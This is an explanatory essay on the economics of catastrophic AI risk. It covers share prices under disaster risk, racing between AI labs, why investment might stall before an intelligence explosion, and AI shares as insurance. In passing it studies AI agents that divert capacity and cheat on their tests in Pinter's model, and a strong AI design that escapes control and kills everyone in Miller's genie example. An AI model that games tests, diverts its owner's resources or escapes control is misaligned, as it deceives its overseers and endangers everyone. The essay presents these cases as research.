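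How much a household invests depends on what future dividends are worth today. Write q for the chance of the disaster, c₁ for consumption today, Y for output without the disaster, ρY for output with it, and β for the weight people give the future. Pinter assumes logarithmic utility (γ = 1), so marginal utility is 1/c. A unit of consumption in the future without the disaster is worth βc₁(1 − q)/Y today. A unit in the future with the disaster is worth βc₁q/(ρY), because people are poorer there and need it more.

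A share whose dividend is normally 1 pays 1 without the disaster and ρ with it. Its value today, V, is

V = βc₁(1 − q)/Y + ρ × βc₁q/(ρY) = βc₁/Y

The share's value does not depend on the chance of the disaster or its size. If the disaster halves output, the share pays half as much, but each dollar is worth twice as much to people who have lost half their income. These two effects cancel exactly, whether the chance of disaster is 1% or 50%.

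Investors in the model know the odds of disaster and take them fully into account, yet they pay the same for AI capacity as they would if it were safe, given the same consumption today and the same output if no disaster occurs.

The cancellation is exact only when γ = 1. For other values, the disaster multiplies the price by (1 − q) + qρ^(1−γ). The table applies this multiplier to a share that would be worth $100 without the danger, holding today's consumption and normal output constant. It also includes extinction, which is outside Pinter's model because that model always leaves survivors with some income.

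| Danger | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| 10% chance that everyone loses half their income | $97 | $100 | $110 |
| 10% chance of extinction | $90 | $90 | $90 |

At γ = 2, the risk of disaster raises the share's price. After the disaster the share pays half as much, but each dollar is worth four times as much to its owner, so people save more beforehand to have something left. The risk of extinction instead lowers the share's value by 10% at every γ, because nobody would be left to need the money.

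The fall in share prices in that last row affects every company alike. Shares in a bakery lose the same 10% as shares in the AI company that created the risk, so the AI company gains nothing relative to the bakery by becoming safer, and each investor takes the size of the risk as given. The fall therefore doesn't supply the market penalty for danger that Miller's argument left out. Investors do penalize a company for a danger that affects it alone. If there were a 10% chance that an AI company's own product would fail and halve its dividends, while the rest of the economy carried on as usual, its shares would fall from $100 to $95.

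In Pinter's model, investors install too much AI capacity as long as agents divert some of it and the feedback from risk to further diversion isn't too strong. A household buying more capacity ignores what happens when everyone does the same. Wages rise, which makes it more expensive to turn useful AI work into profit, so agents divert more. The extra diversion makes people more likely to suffer the disaster. The higher risk also leads agents to divert even more, because a disaster would cut profits but not the agents' test scores.

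In Pinter's numerical example, investors give up 0.200 units of wellbeing for the last unit of capacity they choose to buy, which benefits society by only 0.141. The best amount of capacity is about 14% below what they install. This result also holds locally for other values of γ, so it doesn't depend on the risk cancelling out of the price.

The result depends on how many industries there are. Pinter adds a second industry, so that the economy makes both software and electronic devices, and consumers want the two together. More AI capacity in devices makes software relatively scarce and more valuable. The software industry's agents then have more reason to do useful work, and total diversion across the economy can fall. In that case, investors put too little into the device industry, and taxing its AI capacity would make people worse off. The effect disappears if consumers can easily replace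 one product with the other. A case for taxing all AI investment would therefore need evidence about which kinds of AI increase the shared danger, which the model can't provide.

### Safety work that pays for itself

Companies also have a financial reason to prevent their AI systems from misbehaving. Customers pay for software that works, and an AI agent that cheats on its tests wastes its owner's computing capacity. Even Miller acknowledged, in a footnote, that a company might adopt a method for making AI friendly if it lowered the chance of commercial failure.

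In Pinter's model, the market also offers some protection. When agents divert more capacity, useful AI work becomes scarcer and wages fall, so each remaining unit of useful work earns more profit. Because the agents care partly about profit, this gives them a reason to return to useful work, an effect Pinter calls price discipline. An agent with somewhat misaligned goals may divert nothing if it would lose enough profit by diverting capacity.

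But this protection can fail when the shared danger is large. If agents expect a disaster to wipe out most profits, they have less to gain from useful work. In Pinter's example, a disaster would destroy 99% of output, and the same economy can settle into either of two stable states. In one, agents divert about 3% of capacity, which puts the chance of disaster at roughly 14%. In the other, they divert about 87%, and disaster is almost certain. No single company can move the economy from the second state to the first by supervising its own agents better.

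Pinter asked frontier language models for plausible values to see where the real economy might stand. Their central answers implied little diversion and only a small effect from the shared danger, but their pessimistic scenarios implied much greater losses. These values are guesses from the same kind of system whose reliability is in question.

The market's protection is weakest for safety work that has no effect on sales. Suppose a company can buy two safety tests for $50 million each. The first catches ordinary errors and brings in $80 million from customers who would otherwise have left, so the company buys it. The second brings in $5 million and lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, which is worth another $2 million to the company, as before. The company turns down the second test because it would gain only $7 million in total, although the test is worth $8 billion to humanity.

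Much safety work falls between these two cases. A method that makes an AI follow instructions more faithfully may both improve the product and make a catastrophe less likely. A company will pay for such a method up to the point where further improvement stops attracting customers. Whether that is enough depends on how closely everyday reliability resembles safety in rare and extreme situations. If an AI could behave well in ordinary use and still be dangerous once it became powerful, customers couldn't learn this from using it. Similarly, the threat of lawsuits gives companies a reason to prevent small accidents but not extinction, since nobody would be left to sue.

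In Pinter's model, owners can buy verification, which makes diversion less attractive to their agents. If all firms buy more of it without changing their AI capacity, wages rise, useful AI work becomes less profitable, and some of the benefit is lost. Moving a little spending from AI capacity to verification does help if firms do it together, but a single firm would be tempted to free-ride.

### Racing for a prize that isn't worth having

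Competition gives companies a further reason to take risks, even when an owner has full control and wants to live. Miller illustrates this with a story in which people each summon a genie without knowing how strong to make it. The genie must be strong enough to be useful, but one that is too strong destroys the world.

In AI terms, suppose there is a 60% chance that a weak design would succeed while a strong one would escape control and kill everyone, and a 40% chance that only a strong design would succeed and a weak one would be useless. A lone company interested only in profit chooses the weak design, because it pays off 60% of the time. But if the company has rivals who, in the first case, have an 80% chance of destroying the world themselves, the weak design pays off only 12% of the time (20% of 60%), while the strong one still pays off 40% of the time. The company then switches to the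 strong design, which increases the danger for everyone.

With these numbers, the company would still keep the weak design if its owners valued their lives at more than about 2.3 times the prize. But without rivals, they would have chosen the weak design even if they didn't value their lives at all.

Miller finds that companies could become either more or less reckless if the prize shrinks when several of them succeed. Both sides become more reckless in a military competition, where each would suffer badly if only the other succeeded.

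*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a formal model of competing firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. A firm that puts more into speed is more likely to reach AGI first, while putting more into safety delays AGI but makes it less likely to cause doom, meaning a catastrophe that hits everyone. In the model, if the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more dangerous.

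The model also has a critical number of firms, above which the firms keep racing although AGI has a negative expected value even for the winner. With fewer firms, reaching AGI is worth more to the winner than the risk it brings.

Suppose, for example, that winning is worth 100 to a firm if everyone survives, and that every firm loses 300 if doom occurs, whoever causes it. Suppose also that the chance of doom is the same whichever firm wins.

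| Chance of doom | Expected value to the winner | Expected value to a loser | Advantage of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +60 | −30 | 90 |
| 25% | 0 | −75 | 75 |
| 40% | −60 | −120 | 60 |

At a 40% chance of doom, every firm would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that believes somebody will build it expects −60 if it wins and −120 if it loses, so it prefers to win. The cost of doom is the same either way, so it doesn't affect the firm's choice, just as the foom outcome didn't affect the choice between shares and a bond for Miller's investor. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result for two countries deciding when to deploy AGI. Waiting gives each country more time for safety research, but the risk of catastrophe doesn't affect which of them wants to go first, because they share it.

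Dropping out of the race makes sense if it lowers the chance of doom enough. If a firm's withdrawal lowered the chance of doom in the last row of the table from 40% to 15%, its expected loss from doom would be 45, less than the 60 it loses by winning. So the argument for racing weakens as the number of firms falls, and it is weakest for a leader whose rivals are far behind or much more careful. It is strongest for a firm that believes its rivals are more reckless than itself, and firms can easily believe this.

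According to the University of Chicago Harris School (2026), where two of the three economists work, the model may help explain why some AI executives warn of catastrophe while spending billions of dollars on the technology that could cause it. It may also explain why they ask for regulation, since a common rule would relieve each firm of the pressure to give up safety to keep up. A firm could also gain by committing to a slower and safer approach, if its competitors believed the commitment and slowed down too.

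Taking resources away from firms doesn't always make the race safer. In the model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer. It also raises the risk when the number of firms is above the critical number, but when there are few firms it can lower the risk, because they then spend more on safety as well as on speed.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) tries to separate how much of the racing comes from neglect of the shared danger and how much from the wish to win. In the main example, three laboratories take AI from automating the work of machine-learning engineers to surpassing human scientists in every field. When they race, this takes 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all followed the single pace that best served their joint interests, it would take 69 months, and the chance would be 4.1%.

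Gan measures a laboratory's recklessness by how much hazard it accepts to save a month. The racing laboratories accept 8.3% for each month saved. Impatience and the fact that each laboratory bears only part of the hazard it adds would account for only 0.75%. The rest comes from the contest for commercial leadership. Removing the contest first would close over 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common pace. The two causes reinforce each other, so the contest's share of the gap depends on which cause is removed first. Averaged over both orders, its share is 65%, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

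These percentages are model results, not measurements of real companies. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario, then set how much speed matters to winning so that the laboratories would choose to spend half their computing power on research. This choice builds a strong motive to race into the model. The comparison also counts only what the laboratories stand to lose. If it included everyone else's lives, neglect of the shared danger would account for more of the gap between racing and the pace that would be best for humanity.

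Even so, safety spending alone may not be enough. In the model, if every laboratory had to put 25% of its computing power into safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe in the race would fall only from 75% to 53.6%. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit speed. Gan expects the race to continue at the same speed, because each laboratory would still gain as much by going faster.

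Gan also considers what would happen if every laboratory published its discoveries immediately. No laboratory could then get ahead of the others, and each would bear all of the hazard that its research added, since its findings would advance every other laboratory too. In the model, laboratories slow down to the common pace without a rule requiring it. Gan doesn't expect actual open-source releases to work this well, because real laboratories publish late and withhold some results, and open publication would also help foreign rivals.

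## Why investment could stall just before an explosion

Companies racing to build AI need investors, and the danger these companies create gives Miller's small investor no selfish reason to turn them down. But when investors choose between buying AI shares and spending the money now, the prospect of an intelligence explosion can make them stop investing, even if they expect it to go well.

### Where the argument comes from

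This argument appears to be Miller's too. In *Miller's Singularity Rising*, a review of an advance copy of Miller's 2012 book, Hanson credits Miller with two original contributions to the subject. One is that private firms may do too little to prevent the destruction of the world, because preventing it is a public good. The other is that development might slow down just before an expected explosion "if investors think non-investors will gain or lose just as much as investors". The possible losses include extinction, which would harm both groups equally.

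Miller had already linked people's expectations about AI to their saving. The Kurzweil Library's *Expectation of Machine Intelligence Could Change Social Behavior, Says Economist* (2008) summarises a conference talk about the singularity, a broader name for the upheaval that an intelligence explosion would cause. Miller predicted that people who came to believe in the singularity would save less for retirement, which would raise interest rates, and spend more on surviving until it happened, for example by buying safer cars. Believers have to buy safer cars themselves because a safer car mainly protects its buyer, but they can leave the funding of AI to others.

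Investors can hold back before an explosion only if they see it coming. Miller gave an example of a warning sign in *The impact of expecting a singularity* (2011). If someone simulated a chimpanzee's brain on a computer, put it in a robot's body and found that it behaved like a real chimpanzee, many technology experts would conclude that a simulated human brain was possible. People could eventually run a million copies of that brain at a million times the speed.

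*Singularity Hypotheses* (2013), a review on the blog Bayesian Investor, doubts that small investors would recognise such a project. The company might keep it quiet, and even an accurate report would sound much like reports of earlier projects that failed. The review responds to Miller's argument about reckless companies, but the doubt applies more strongly here because investors would also need some idea of when the explosion would happen. Secrecy is less of an obstacle than it was in 2013, now that Anthropic publishes estimates of the share of its research that its own AI leads.

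### When an investor would pay

Consider a small investor whose money affects neither the chance of an explosion nor its date. Today's consumption counts as 1, and investing means giving up a share k of it. After the explosion, investors consume I times today's level and non-investors N times. Non-investors might get richer because AI makes goods cheaper, or because governments tax the profits and share them out. If u(c) is the wellbeing that a person gets from consuming c, the investor pays when

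D × [u(I) − u(N)] > u(1) − u(1 − k)

The right-hand side is the wellbeing that the investor gives up today. The bracket on the left is the extra wellbeing from having invested. D discounts it for impatience and for the chance that the investor won't be alive to enjoy it. If impatience takes off 5% and the chance of extinction is 10%, D is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86.

The bracket contains u(N) rather than u(1) because the explosion happens whether or not this person invests, so they would be rich even without investing.

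This example ignores impatience and extinction, so D = 1. An investor gives up 10% of today's consumption. After the explosion, investors consume 150 times today's level and non-investors 100 times. At γ = 1, wellbeing is the natural logarithm of consumption. The gain from investing is therefore ln 150 − ln 100, or 0.405, which exceeds the loss of ln 1 − ln 0.9, or 0.105, so people choose to invest.

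At γ = 2, wellbeing is −1/c. The gain is 1/100 − 1/150, or 0.003, while the loss is 1/0.9 − 1, or 0.111. The investor now refuses, because the loss is 33 times the gain. The investor's decision changes at a γ of about 1.28, so people who differ only moderately in how much they value extra wealth could make opposite choices.

The investor at γ = 2 declines to sacrifice 0.1 for an extra 50 later, which is a 500-fold return. They will consume 100 times as much as today even without investing, so an extra dollar then will be worth only one ten-thousandth as much to them as a dollar now. They would therefore need a 10,000-fold return to break even on a small investment. At γ = 1 they would need only a 100-fold return.

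Benefits that last for decades don't help much either. The calculation treats the time after the explosion as a single period, the same length as the sacrifice. If the investor instead received the extra 50 units over fifty such periods, one per period, the gain at γ = 2 would rise only from 0.003 to 0.005.

The investor's decision depends heavily on what happens to non-investors. The following table keeps I at 150, γ at 2 and the cost at 0.111.

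| Non-investors' consumption compared with today (N) | Gain from investing | Does the investor pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 time (no change) | 0.993 | Yes |
| 5 times | 0.193 | Yes |
| 8.5 times | 0.111 | Break-even |
| 20 times | 0.043 | No |
| 100 times | 0.003 | No |

An investor gladly pays if they expect the explosion to leave everyone else no richer than today, but refuses if they expect it to make everyone else about nine times richer.

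In practice I and N may rise together. The Astral Codex Ten post *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an argument that everyone will have equally good AI investment advisers after the singularity and so earn the same return. A person who started 1.5 times as rich as a neighbour would then stay 1.5 times as rich. If investors always get 1.5 times what non-investors get, the gain at γ = 2 is 1/(3N), and the investor stops paying once N passes 3.

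The same post suggests that inequality may rise sharply just before the singularity, as AI shares rise by orders of magnitude relative to everything else. A wider gap gives people more reason to invest, but only up to a point. If investors ended up 100 times as rich as non-investors instead of 1.5 times, the switch would come at N = 8.9 instead of N = 3. Beyond N = 9, no return would make it worthwhile for an investor with γ = 2 to give up 10% of today's consumption, because even infinite wealth would add less utility than the 0.111 they would lose today.

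Danger has a weaker effect in this example. At γ = 1, with N back at 100 and I at 150, the investor keeps paying until D falls below 0.26. Ignoring impatience, a D of 0.26 corresponds to a 74% chance of extinction.

Investment could stall even if money keeps its value, which it loses in Miller's story about shares and bonds. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the popular claim that money won't matter after AGI "most likely completely incorrect". Money does still matter in the example, where investors can buy 50% more than non-investors. But at γ = 2, the difference isn't worth giving up a tenth of their present consumption.

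### Free-riding and falling marginal utility

The investor has two reasons to refuse. They can free-ride, because non-investors share in the gains, and falling marginal utility makes the extra share they would get by investing less valuable. The next table separates these two reasons by showing how many units of wellbeing the investor gains for each unit given up. The investor refuses if this ratio is below 1.

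| | Non-investors gain nothing (N = 1) | Non-investors gain a lot (N = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 48 | 3.8 |
| γ = 2 | 8.9 | 0.03 |

Either change alone leaves a large margin in favour of investing, but together they eliminate it. This is because a high γ matters most to people who are already rich, and sharing the gains makes even someone who refuses to invest rich.

Free-riding alone can stop investment if non-investors gain or lose just as much as investors, as in Hanson's summary. In that case, I equals N and the bracket in the investment condition is zero for every γ, so no selfish small investor pays anything. If investors keep some advantage, falling marginal utility determines how large it must be for them to invest.

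By contrast, falling marginal utility does little to stop a person's first investment if non-investors get nothing. At γ = 2 and N = 1, the investor would refuse only if investing meant giving up about half of today's consumption.

It can stop the second investment, though. Someone who already owns enough AI shares to consume 150 times today's level after the explosion might be able to raise this to 200 times by giving up another 10% now. The gain would be 1/150 − 1/200, or less than 0.002, against a cost of 0.111. This person is counting on other people's money to bring about the explosion that will make the existing shares valuable. So early backers could stop buying even if non-investors would get nothing, although newcomers would still have good reason to take their place.

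### Investors whose money makes a difference

The calculation changes for an investor who can decide whether the explosion happens. If the investor refuses to pay, everyone stays at today's level of consumption. Paying therefore raises the investor's consumption from 1 to 150 rather than from 100 to 150. At γ = 2 the gain is 1 − 1/150, or 0.993, about nine times the cost, so the investor pays even though everyone else gets most of the benefit free. The investor would also have to weigh any danger from the explosion.

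Most investors are somewhere between powerless and decisive. Let p be the chance that the explosion happens only if this investor pays. With D = 1, and an explosion that is certain if they do pay, the investment condition becomes

[u(I) − u(N)] + p × [u(N) − u(1)] > u(1) − u(1 − k)

In the example with γ = 2, this condition becomes 0.003 + 0.99p > 0.111, so the investor pays if p is above about 11%. A government or a founder with a controlling stake might have that much influence over a particular project, but someone buying a few shares in a company with millions of shareholders does not.

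Miller wrote in a footnote to the 2012 chapter that small investors who tried to make a utopian explosion more likely would essentially be accepting Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward justifies a sacrifice. For a selfish investor with γ = 2, the reward is finite, because no amount of consumption can raise wellbeing by more than 1 unit above today's level. A one-in-a-million chance of causing the explosion is then worth at most 0.000001 units, far less than the cost of 0.111.

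An altruist would count the benefit to everyone. If the explosion were safe and raised the wellbeing of 8 billion people from 1 to 100, a one-in-a-million chance of causing it would be worth about 792,000 units of wellbeing in total. A small investor who considers only their own share has as much reason to ignore this benefit as they had to ignore the harm of funding a dangerous project, because in both cases almost all of the effect falls on other people.

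Selfish investors would vote for a rule that made all investors contribute, because each would give up 0.111 and gain 0.993. A safe explosion whose gains reached everyone would be a public good, and investors would underfund it for the same reason that Bob and Sally don't get their radio station.

If there are only a few wealthy investors, and any of them could pay for the last stage alone, they face a volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone wants somebody to pay but would prefer it to be somebody else. Let b be the benefit to each investor if at least one of them pays, and c the net cost to an investor who pays. In the example with γ = 2, b is 0.99, the gain from moving from 1 to 100. The net cost c is 0.108, which is the 0.111 the investor gives up today minus the extra 0.003 gained by ending at 150 instead of 100.

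Suppose there are n such investors, and each holds back with probability q. One who pays gets b − c for certain. One who holds back gets b unless all the others hold back too, which happens with probability q^(n−1). If the investors can't agree on who should pay and all behave alike, the stable value of q is the one at which paying and holding back are equally attractive:

b − c = b × (1 − q^(n−1))

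This gives q^(n−1) = c/b. The chance that nobody pays is q^n, so

P(nobody pays) = (c/b)^(n/(n−1))

| Number of investors able to pay | Chance that a given investor pays | Chance that nobody pays |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 43% | 6.3% |
| 10 | 22% | 8.5% |
| 100 | 2.2% | 10.6% |

Adding investors makes the project more likely to go unfunded, even though more money is available. But the chance of this never rises above c/b, because an investor who thought it was higher would pay. That limit is 10.9% if paying means sacrificing 10% of consumption, and 67% if it means sacrificing 40%. If the sacrifice is about half of consumption, c reaches b, and nobody pays even if there is only one investor.

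If everyone knows that one government or founder is determined to go ahead, the other investors can safely leave the funding to them, and the project still gets its money. If nobody pays this year, somebody may pay next year, so the dilemma might only delay an explosion. The chance to try again also gives each investor more reason to wait.

The volunteer's dilemma therefore poorly explains a long investment pause unless the sacrifice is very large. A more likely cause is that a project needs money from so many people that no one person's contribution decides whether it goes ahead. AI development already costs far more each year than almost anyone could pay alone. A project that needed contributions from exactly five people would be easier to fund than one that needed any five million out of ten million. Each of the five would know that refusing would end the project, so each would pay if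 confident that the other four would too.

### Why the pause would come late

The example so far assumes that the investor receives nothing before the explosion. Real AI companies sell products, so early investors can earn ordinary profits for years while the money still makes a real difference to their lives. Someone who invests just before the explosion gets almost all of their return after it, when they are already rich.

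Suppose a $100 investment will be worth $50,000 after the explosion. If γ = 2 and non-investors then consume 100 times as much as they do today, each dollar after the explosion is worth one ten-thousandth of a dollar today, so the $50,000 is worth only about $5. The rest of the return has to come from profits earned before the explosion. The table compares a project that pays $8 a year until the explosion with one that pays $40 a year, valuing everything in today's dollars and ignoring impatience.

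| Expected wait until the explosion | Project paying $8 a year | Project paying $40 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | $165 | $805 |
| 10 years | $85 | $405 |
| 5 years | $45 | $205 |
| 2 years | $21 | $85 |
| 1 year | $13 | $45 |

Both projects are worth more than $100 when the explosion is 20 years away. The slower one stops being worth funding when the expected wait falls below about 12 years, and the faster one at about 2.4 years. So investors stop funding a project when too little time is left to earn back its cost. Power stations and factories might lose their funding well before computer chips that pay for themselves quickly, even if the AI industry needs all three.

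Selling the shares just before the explosion would help an investor avoid the problem only if the buyer expected the explosion later or cared more about being very rich. Any buyer would have to give up consumption to own something about to become far less useful. If buyers had the same expectations as sellers, the price would already have fallen.

At γ = 1 there is no late pause in this example, because the $50,000 is worth $500 in today's terms, enough to justify the investment even on the last day.

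### Why it might be a slowdown

If investors hold back and AI development needs their money, the explosion they are worried about is delayed. New projects then have longer to earn ordinary profits, so at some point investing becomes worthwhile again.

Suppose nobody can predict the exact date of the explosion, but the average wait is one year at full funding and is inversely proportional to funding, so halving the money doubles the wait. Investors will fund the $40-a-year project only if they expect to wait at least 2.4 years. Funding therefore falls to about 42% of its full level, and the average wait rises to 2.4 years. Funding settles there because a longer wait would make a new $100 project worth more than it cost, bringing investors back, while a shorter wait would make some leave again. The explosion still comes, but on average 1.4 years later than at full funding.

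The fall in funding would be much larger if progress depended less on money. If halving the budget lengthened the wait by only 20%, funding would have to drop by about 96% to push the average wait to 2.4 years. If an explosion no longer needed outside investors at all, their leaving wouldn't delay it, so nothing would bring them back and they might stop investing altogether.

The pause would also be weaker if the explosion were gradual. Hanson doubts it would be sudden, and he quotes a passage from the book in which Miller explains why by comparing a sudden explosion to a James Bond plot. A villain with a private island and a few henchmen is very unlikely to out-invent the rest of the world's weapons developers. By the same reasoning, an AI only slightly cleverer than the mathematician John von Neumann would have no chance of out-inventing the rest of humanity before people could respond.

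Consumption might instead start growing at 30% a year, with a project's profits growing at the same rate. At γ = 2, each year's profit would then be 30% larger than the last but add roughly 23% less wellbeing, because the project's owner would be richer. $100 put into the faster project just as the growth begins is worth $133 in today's terms if the project lasts indefinitely, so investors would keep funding it. The same $100 in the slower project is worth only $27, so they would turn that one down. If consumption doubled every year, $100 in even the faster project would be worth only $40.

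### Owners who run out of customers

Rich owners might also stop investing after the machines have arrived. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas illustrates this with an island of 100 workers and 10 owners who live on fish and coconuts. The workers spend everything they earn. Each owner consumes ten fish and ten coconuts a day and wants no more.

When self-operating nets are invented, the workers who used to fish move to harvesting coconuts. They may be better off, because fish is now much cheaper. But when an automatic harvester takes over the coconuts too, the workers have no wages and can't buy anything. The owners still want only 200 items a day between them. Their machines could already produce 10,000, and nobody would buy the extra output, so the owners have no reason to pay for more machines.

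Imas turns the story into a model in which firms produce only as much as people will buy. Part of people's spending is fixed, and the rest depends on their income. In a numerical example, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, while owners spend 20. Workers start with 60% of all income, so on average people spend 62 cents of each extra dollar. With fixed spending of 38, output is 38/(1 − 0.62), or 100. AI then reduces the workers' share of income to 5% and lowers prices by 30%. People now spend an average of only 23.5 cents of each extra dollar, while cheaper goods raise fixed spending only to 40. Output drops to 40/(1 − 0.235), or about 52, although the economy could produce far more.

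This version leaves out investment, which could in principle absorb the money the owners don't spend. When Imas adds it, investment starts at 15% of output and would have to rise above 50% to keep output at 100. If interest rates can't fall far enough to raise investment that much, output drops to about 37, and the stock of machines shrinks too.

Imas doesn't expect AI to shrink the economy. For that to happen, workers would have to lose nearly all their income while governments did nothing, and the rich would have to run out of things to want. People have repeatedly found new things to want, such as air conditioning and international travel. Imas thinks slower growth from weak demand is a more realistic danger.

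Imas also discusses a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which investment falls because people can't afford to save. Automation first raises wages in software, then lowers them as firms reuse old code instead of paying people to write more. Young workers save out of their wages, so lower wages leave less money to invest in machines. In one simulation, national income rises by 7.8% and then falls to 4.2% below where it started, while the capital stock shrinks by 65%.

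In both of these models, investment falls because ordinary people are too poor. Miller's pause requires them to be rich, or at least investors to expect that they will be. An investor who feared becoming like the workers on Imas's island would have a strong reason to buy AI shares. If non-investors ended up with half of today's consumption, the utility gain from investing at γ = 2 would be 1.993, about 18 times the utility lost by giving up 10% of consumption now.

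A remedy for one problem can therefore worsen the other. Imas recommends a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund that would pay dividends to every citizen and so sustain demand for what the machines produce. Imas expects it to do this without discouraging investment the way a tax on AI companies might. But if people knew in advance that the fund would make non-investors ten times richer than today, an investor with γ = 2 would no longer give up 10% of their consumption now to reach 150 times today's level later.

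## What would keep investors paying

The investment pause depends on people who expect to be rich whether or not they invest. Someone who expects AI to make them poorer has a strong reason to buy shares in it. Others might always find a use for more money, or might invest because they fear whoever will build AI if they don't invest. Some of the funding also doesn't depend on cautious savers.

As before, I and N are what investors and non-investors consume after the explosion, compared with today's consumption of 1.

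### Saving to own the machines

The economist Caleb Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, considers a world where people without wealth can end up with nothing. In the model, AI replaces every worker on the day it arrives, and the wages go to whoever controls the AI systems. A household's share of this AI labour depends on its wealth at that moment:

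AI labour = (k/K)^λ ÷ [average of (k/K)^λ over all households]

Here k is the household's capital, K is the average household's capital, and λ (lambda) sets how much a household's wealth affects the amount of AI labour it gets. At λ = 0, every household gets the same amount. At λ = 1, a household with 10% more capital than its neighbour gets 10% more AI labour, and at λ = 2 it gets 21% more.

A dollar of capital therefore earns its ordinary return and also a claim on AI labour. Households save until the wellbeing they give up today equals the value of both:

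u′(today) = β × E[(1 + r) × u′(next year)] + p × (λ/k) × W

In this equation u′ is marginal utility, β is the weight people give to next year, r is the return on capital, and E is an average over whether AI arrives. Maresca calls the last term the strategic premium. It depends on p, the chance that AI arrives next year, and on W, the value to the household of all the wages its AI labour would then earn.

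Only capital counts towards a household's share of AI labour, so everyone would like to borrow to buy capital. Interest rates have to rise until they no longer want to. Maresca assumes that productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year when AI arrives, and tries two sets of beliefs about the arrival date, one from the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra and the other from the forecasting site Metaculus.

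| λ | One-year rate, Cotra's dates | One-year rate, Metaculus dates | 30-year rate, Cotra's dates | 30-year rate, Metaculus dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.05% | 3.07% | 7.21% | 5.66% |
| 1 | 9.85% | 16.34% | 12.22% | 12.47% |
| 2 | 10.50% | 17.70% | 12.88% | 14.11% |
| 4 | 10.87% | 18.51% | 13.29% | 15.44% |

At λ = 0, households use up capital for the first 5 to 12 years because they expect to be richer later. At λ = 1, they start by saving about 80% of the economy's output, which Maresca admits is extreme. In a sense this saving is also wasted, because the households are identical and all save equally, so none ends up with a larger share of AI labour than it would have had anyway.

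This is a good reason to save, but a weaker reason to fund AI. In the model, any capital secures AI labour, so a block of flats secures as much as AI company shares of the same value, and what people buy doesn't affect when AI arrives.

Maresca also sets γ at 1, the value at which the investors in the earlier examples usually kept paying anyway. The premium is much smaller at γ = 2. If AI wages and household consumption both grow by 30% a year, W is worth about 99 times the first year's wages at γ = 1, because each later year counts for almost as much as the one before, but only about four times at γ = 2. A household with no capital would still be desperate to get some, since it would otherwise have no income, but one that already had plenty would have much less reason to add more.

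### Shares as insurance

People who expect to lose out might also buy AI shares as a kind of insurance. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Andrew Chen (2026) works out how this would affect share prices. Chen is an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, but AI agents wrote nearly all of the paper from Chen's outline.

In the model, founders and early backers own private stakes in AI companies that ordinary households can't buy. Each year there is a small chance of a singularity that raises total consumption by half but halves the typical household's share of it, leaving the household with 75% of its previous consumption. Publicly traded AI companies' part of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%. Since total dividends also grow, each AI stock pays 3.2 times as much as before, while other stocks pay 1.2 times as much.

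Chen uses γ = 4. When a household's consumption falls to 75%, an extra dollar becomes 3.2 times as valuable to it. An AI share then pays 3.2 times as many dollars just when each is worth 3.2 times as much, so its dividend is worth about ten times an ordinary year's. The ratio of a share's price to its yearly dividend is

P/D = A/(1 − A), with A = β(1 + g)^(1−γ) × [(1 − p) + p(1 − ξ) × h^(−γ) × G]

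Here g is ordinary growth (2%), p is the yearly chance of a singularity, and ξ (xi) is the chance that a singularity kills everyone. The household's consumption is multiplied by h in a singularity, and the share's dividend by G. The formula is only a rough guide for AI shares because it assumes that the ratio stays the same after a singularity. With p at 1% and no extinction risk it gives a ratio of 76, while Chen's exact calculation gives 26.5. These are the exact values:

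| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it kills everyone | P/D of AI shares | P/D of other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

So even a 1% yearly chance of losing out doubles the price of AI shares relative to others, which makes it cheaper for AI companies to raise money. A high γ has the opposite effect here from its effect on the investment pause, because these households expect to become poorer. If total consumption rose tenfold instead and the household's share still halved, the household would be five times richer, and at γ = 4 each extra dollar would be worth 1/625 of a dollar today. The AI share would pay 21 times its old dividend, but that payment would be worth only about a thirtieth of an ordinary year's dividend.

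The same fear could also lead people to oppose AI altogether. In an extension of the model, households can stop AI development by giving up 1% of their consumption forever. With γ = 10, they do so even when AI is more than twice as likely to raise their share as to lower it. Chen warns in the preface that the general result behind this example is wrong unless extinction is left out. The model gives extinction a utility of zero, but utility is always negative when γ is above 1, so the model treats extinction as better than survival. This mistake makes AI look too attractive, so it can't be why the households stop it. A person might sensibly buy AI shares and also vote to ban AI.

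### When more money stays useful

People who expect to be rich would keep investing if they expected extra money to stay useful. In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, the economist Philip Trammell imagines a society whose only product is horses. More horses improve people's lives, but only up to a limit. Trammell thinks a middle-class American today lives better than anyone could with unlimited horses and nothing else, so new kinds of goods must have raised the limit.

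In Trammell's model, people spread their consumption C evenly over n kinds of goods, and tire of each kind separately. Marginal utility then depends on C/n, the amount of each good they consume. If consumption and the range of goods both double, an extra dollar is worth as much as before. Leaving out extinction, the Ramsey rule becomes

r = ρ + γ(g_C − g_n)

where g_C is the growth of consumption and g_n is the growth of the range of goods.

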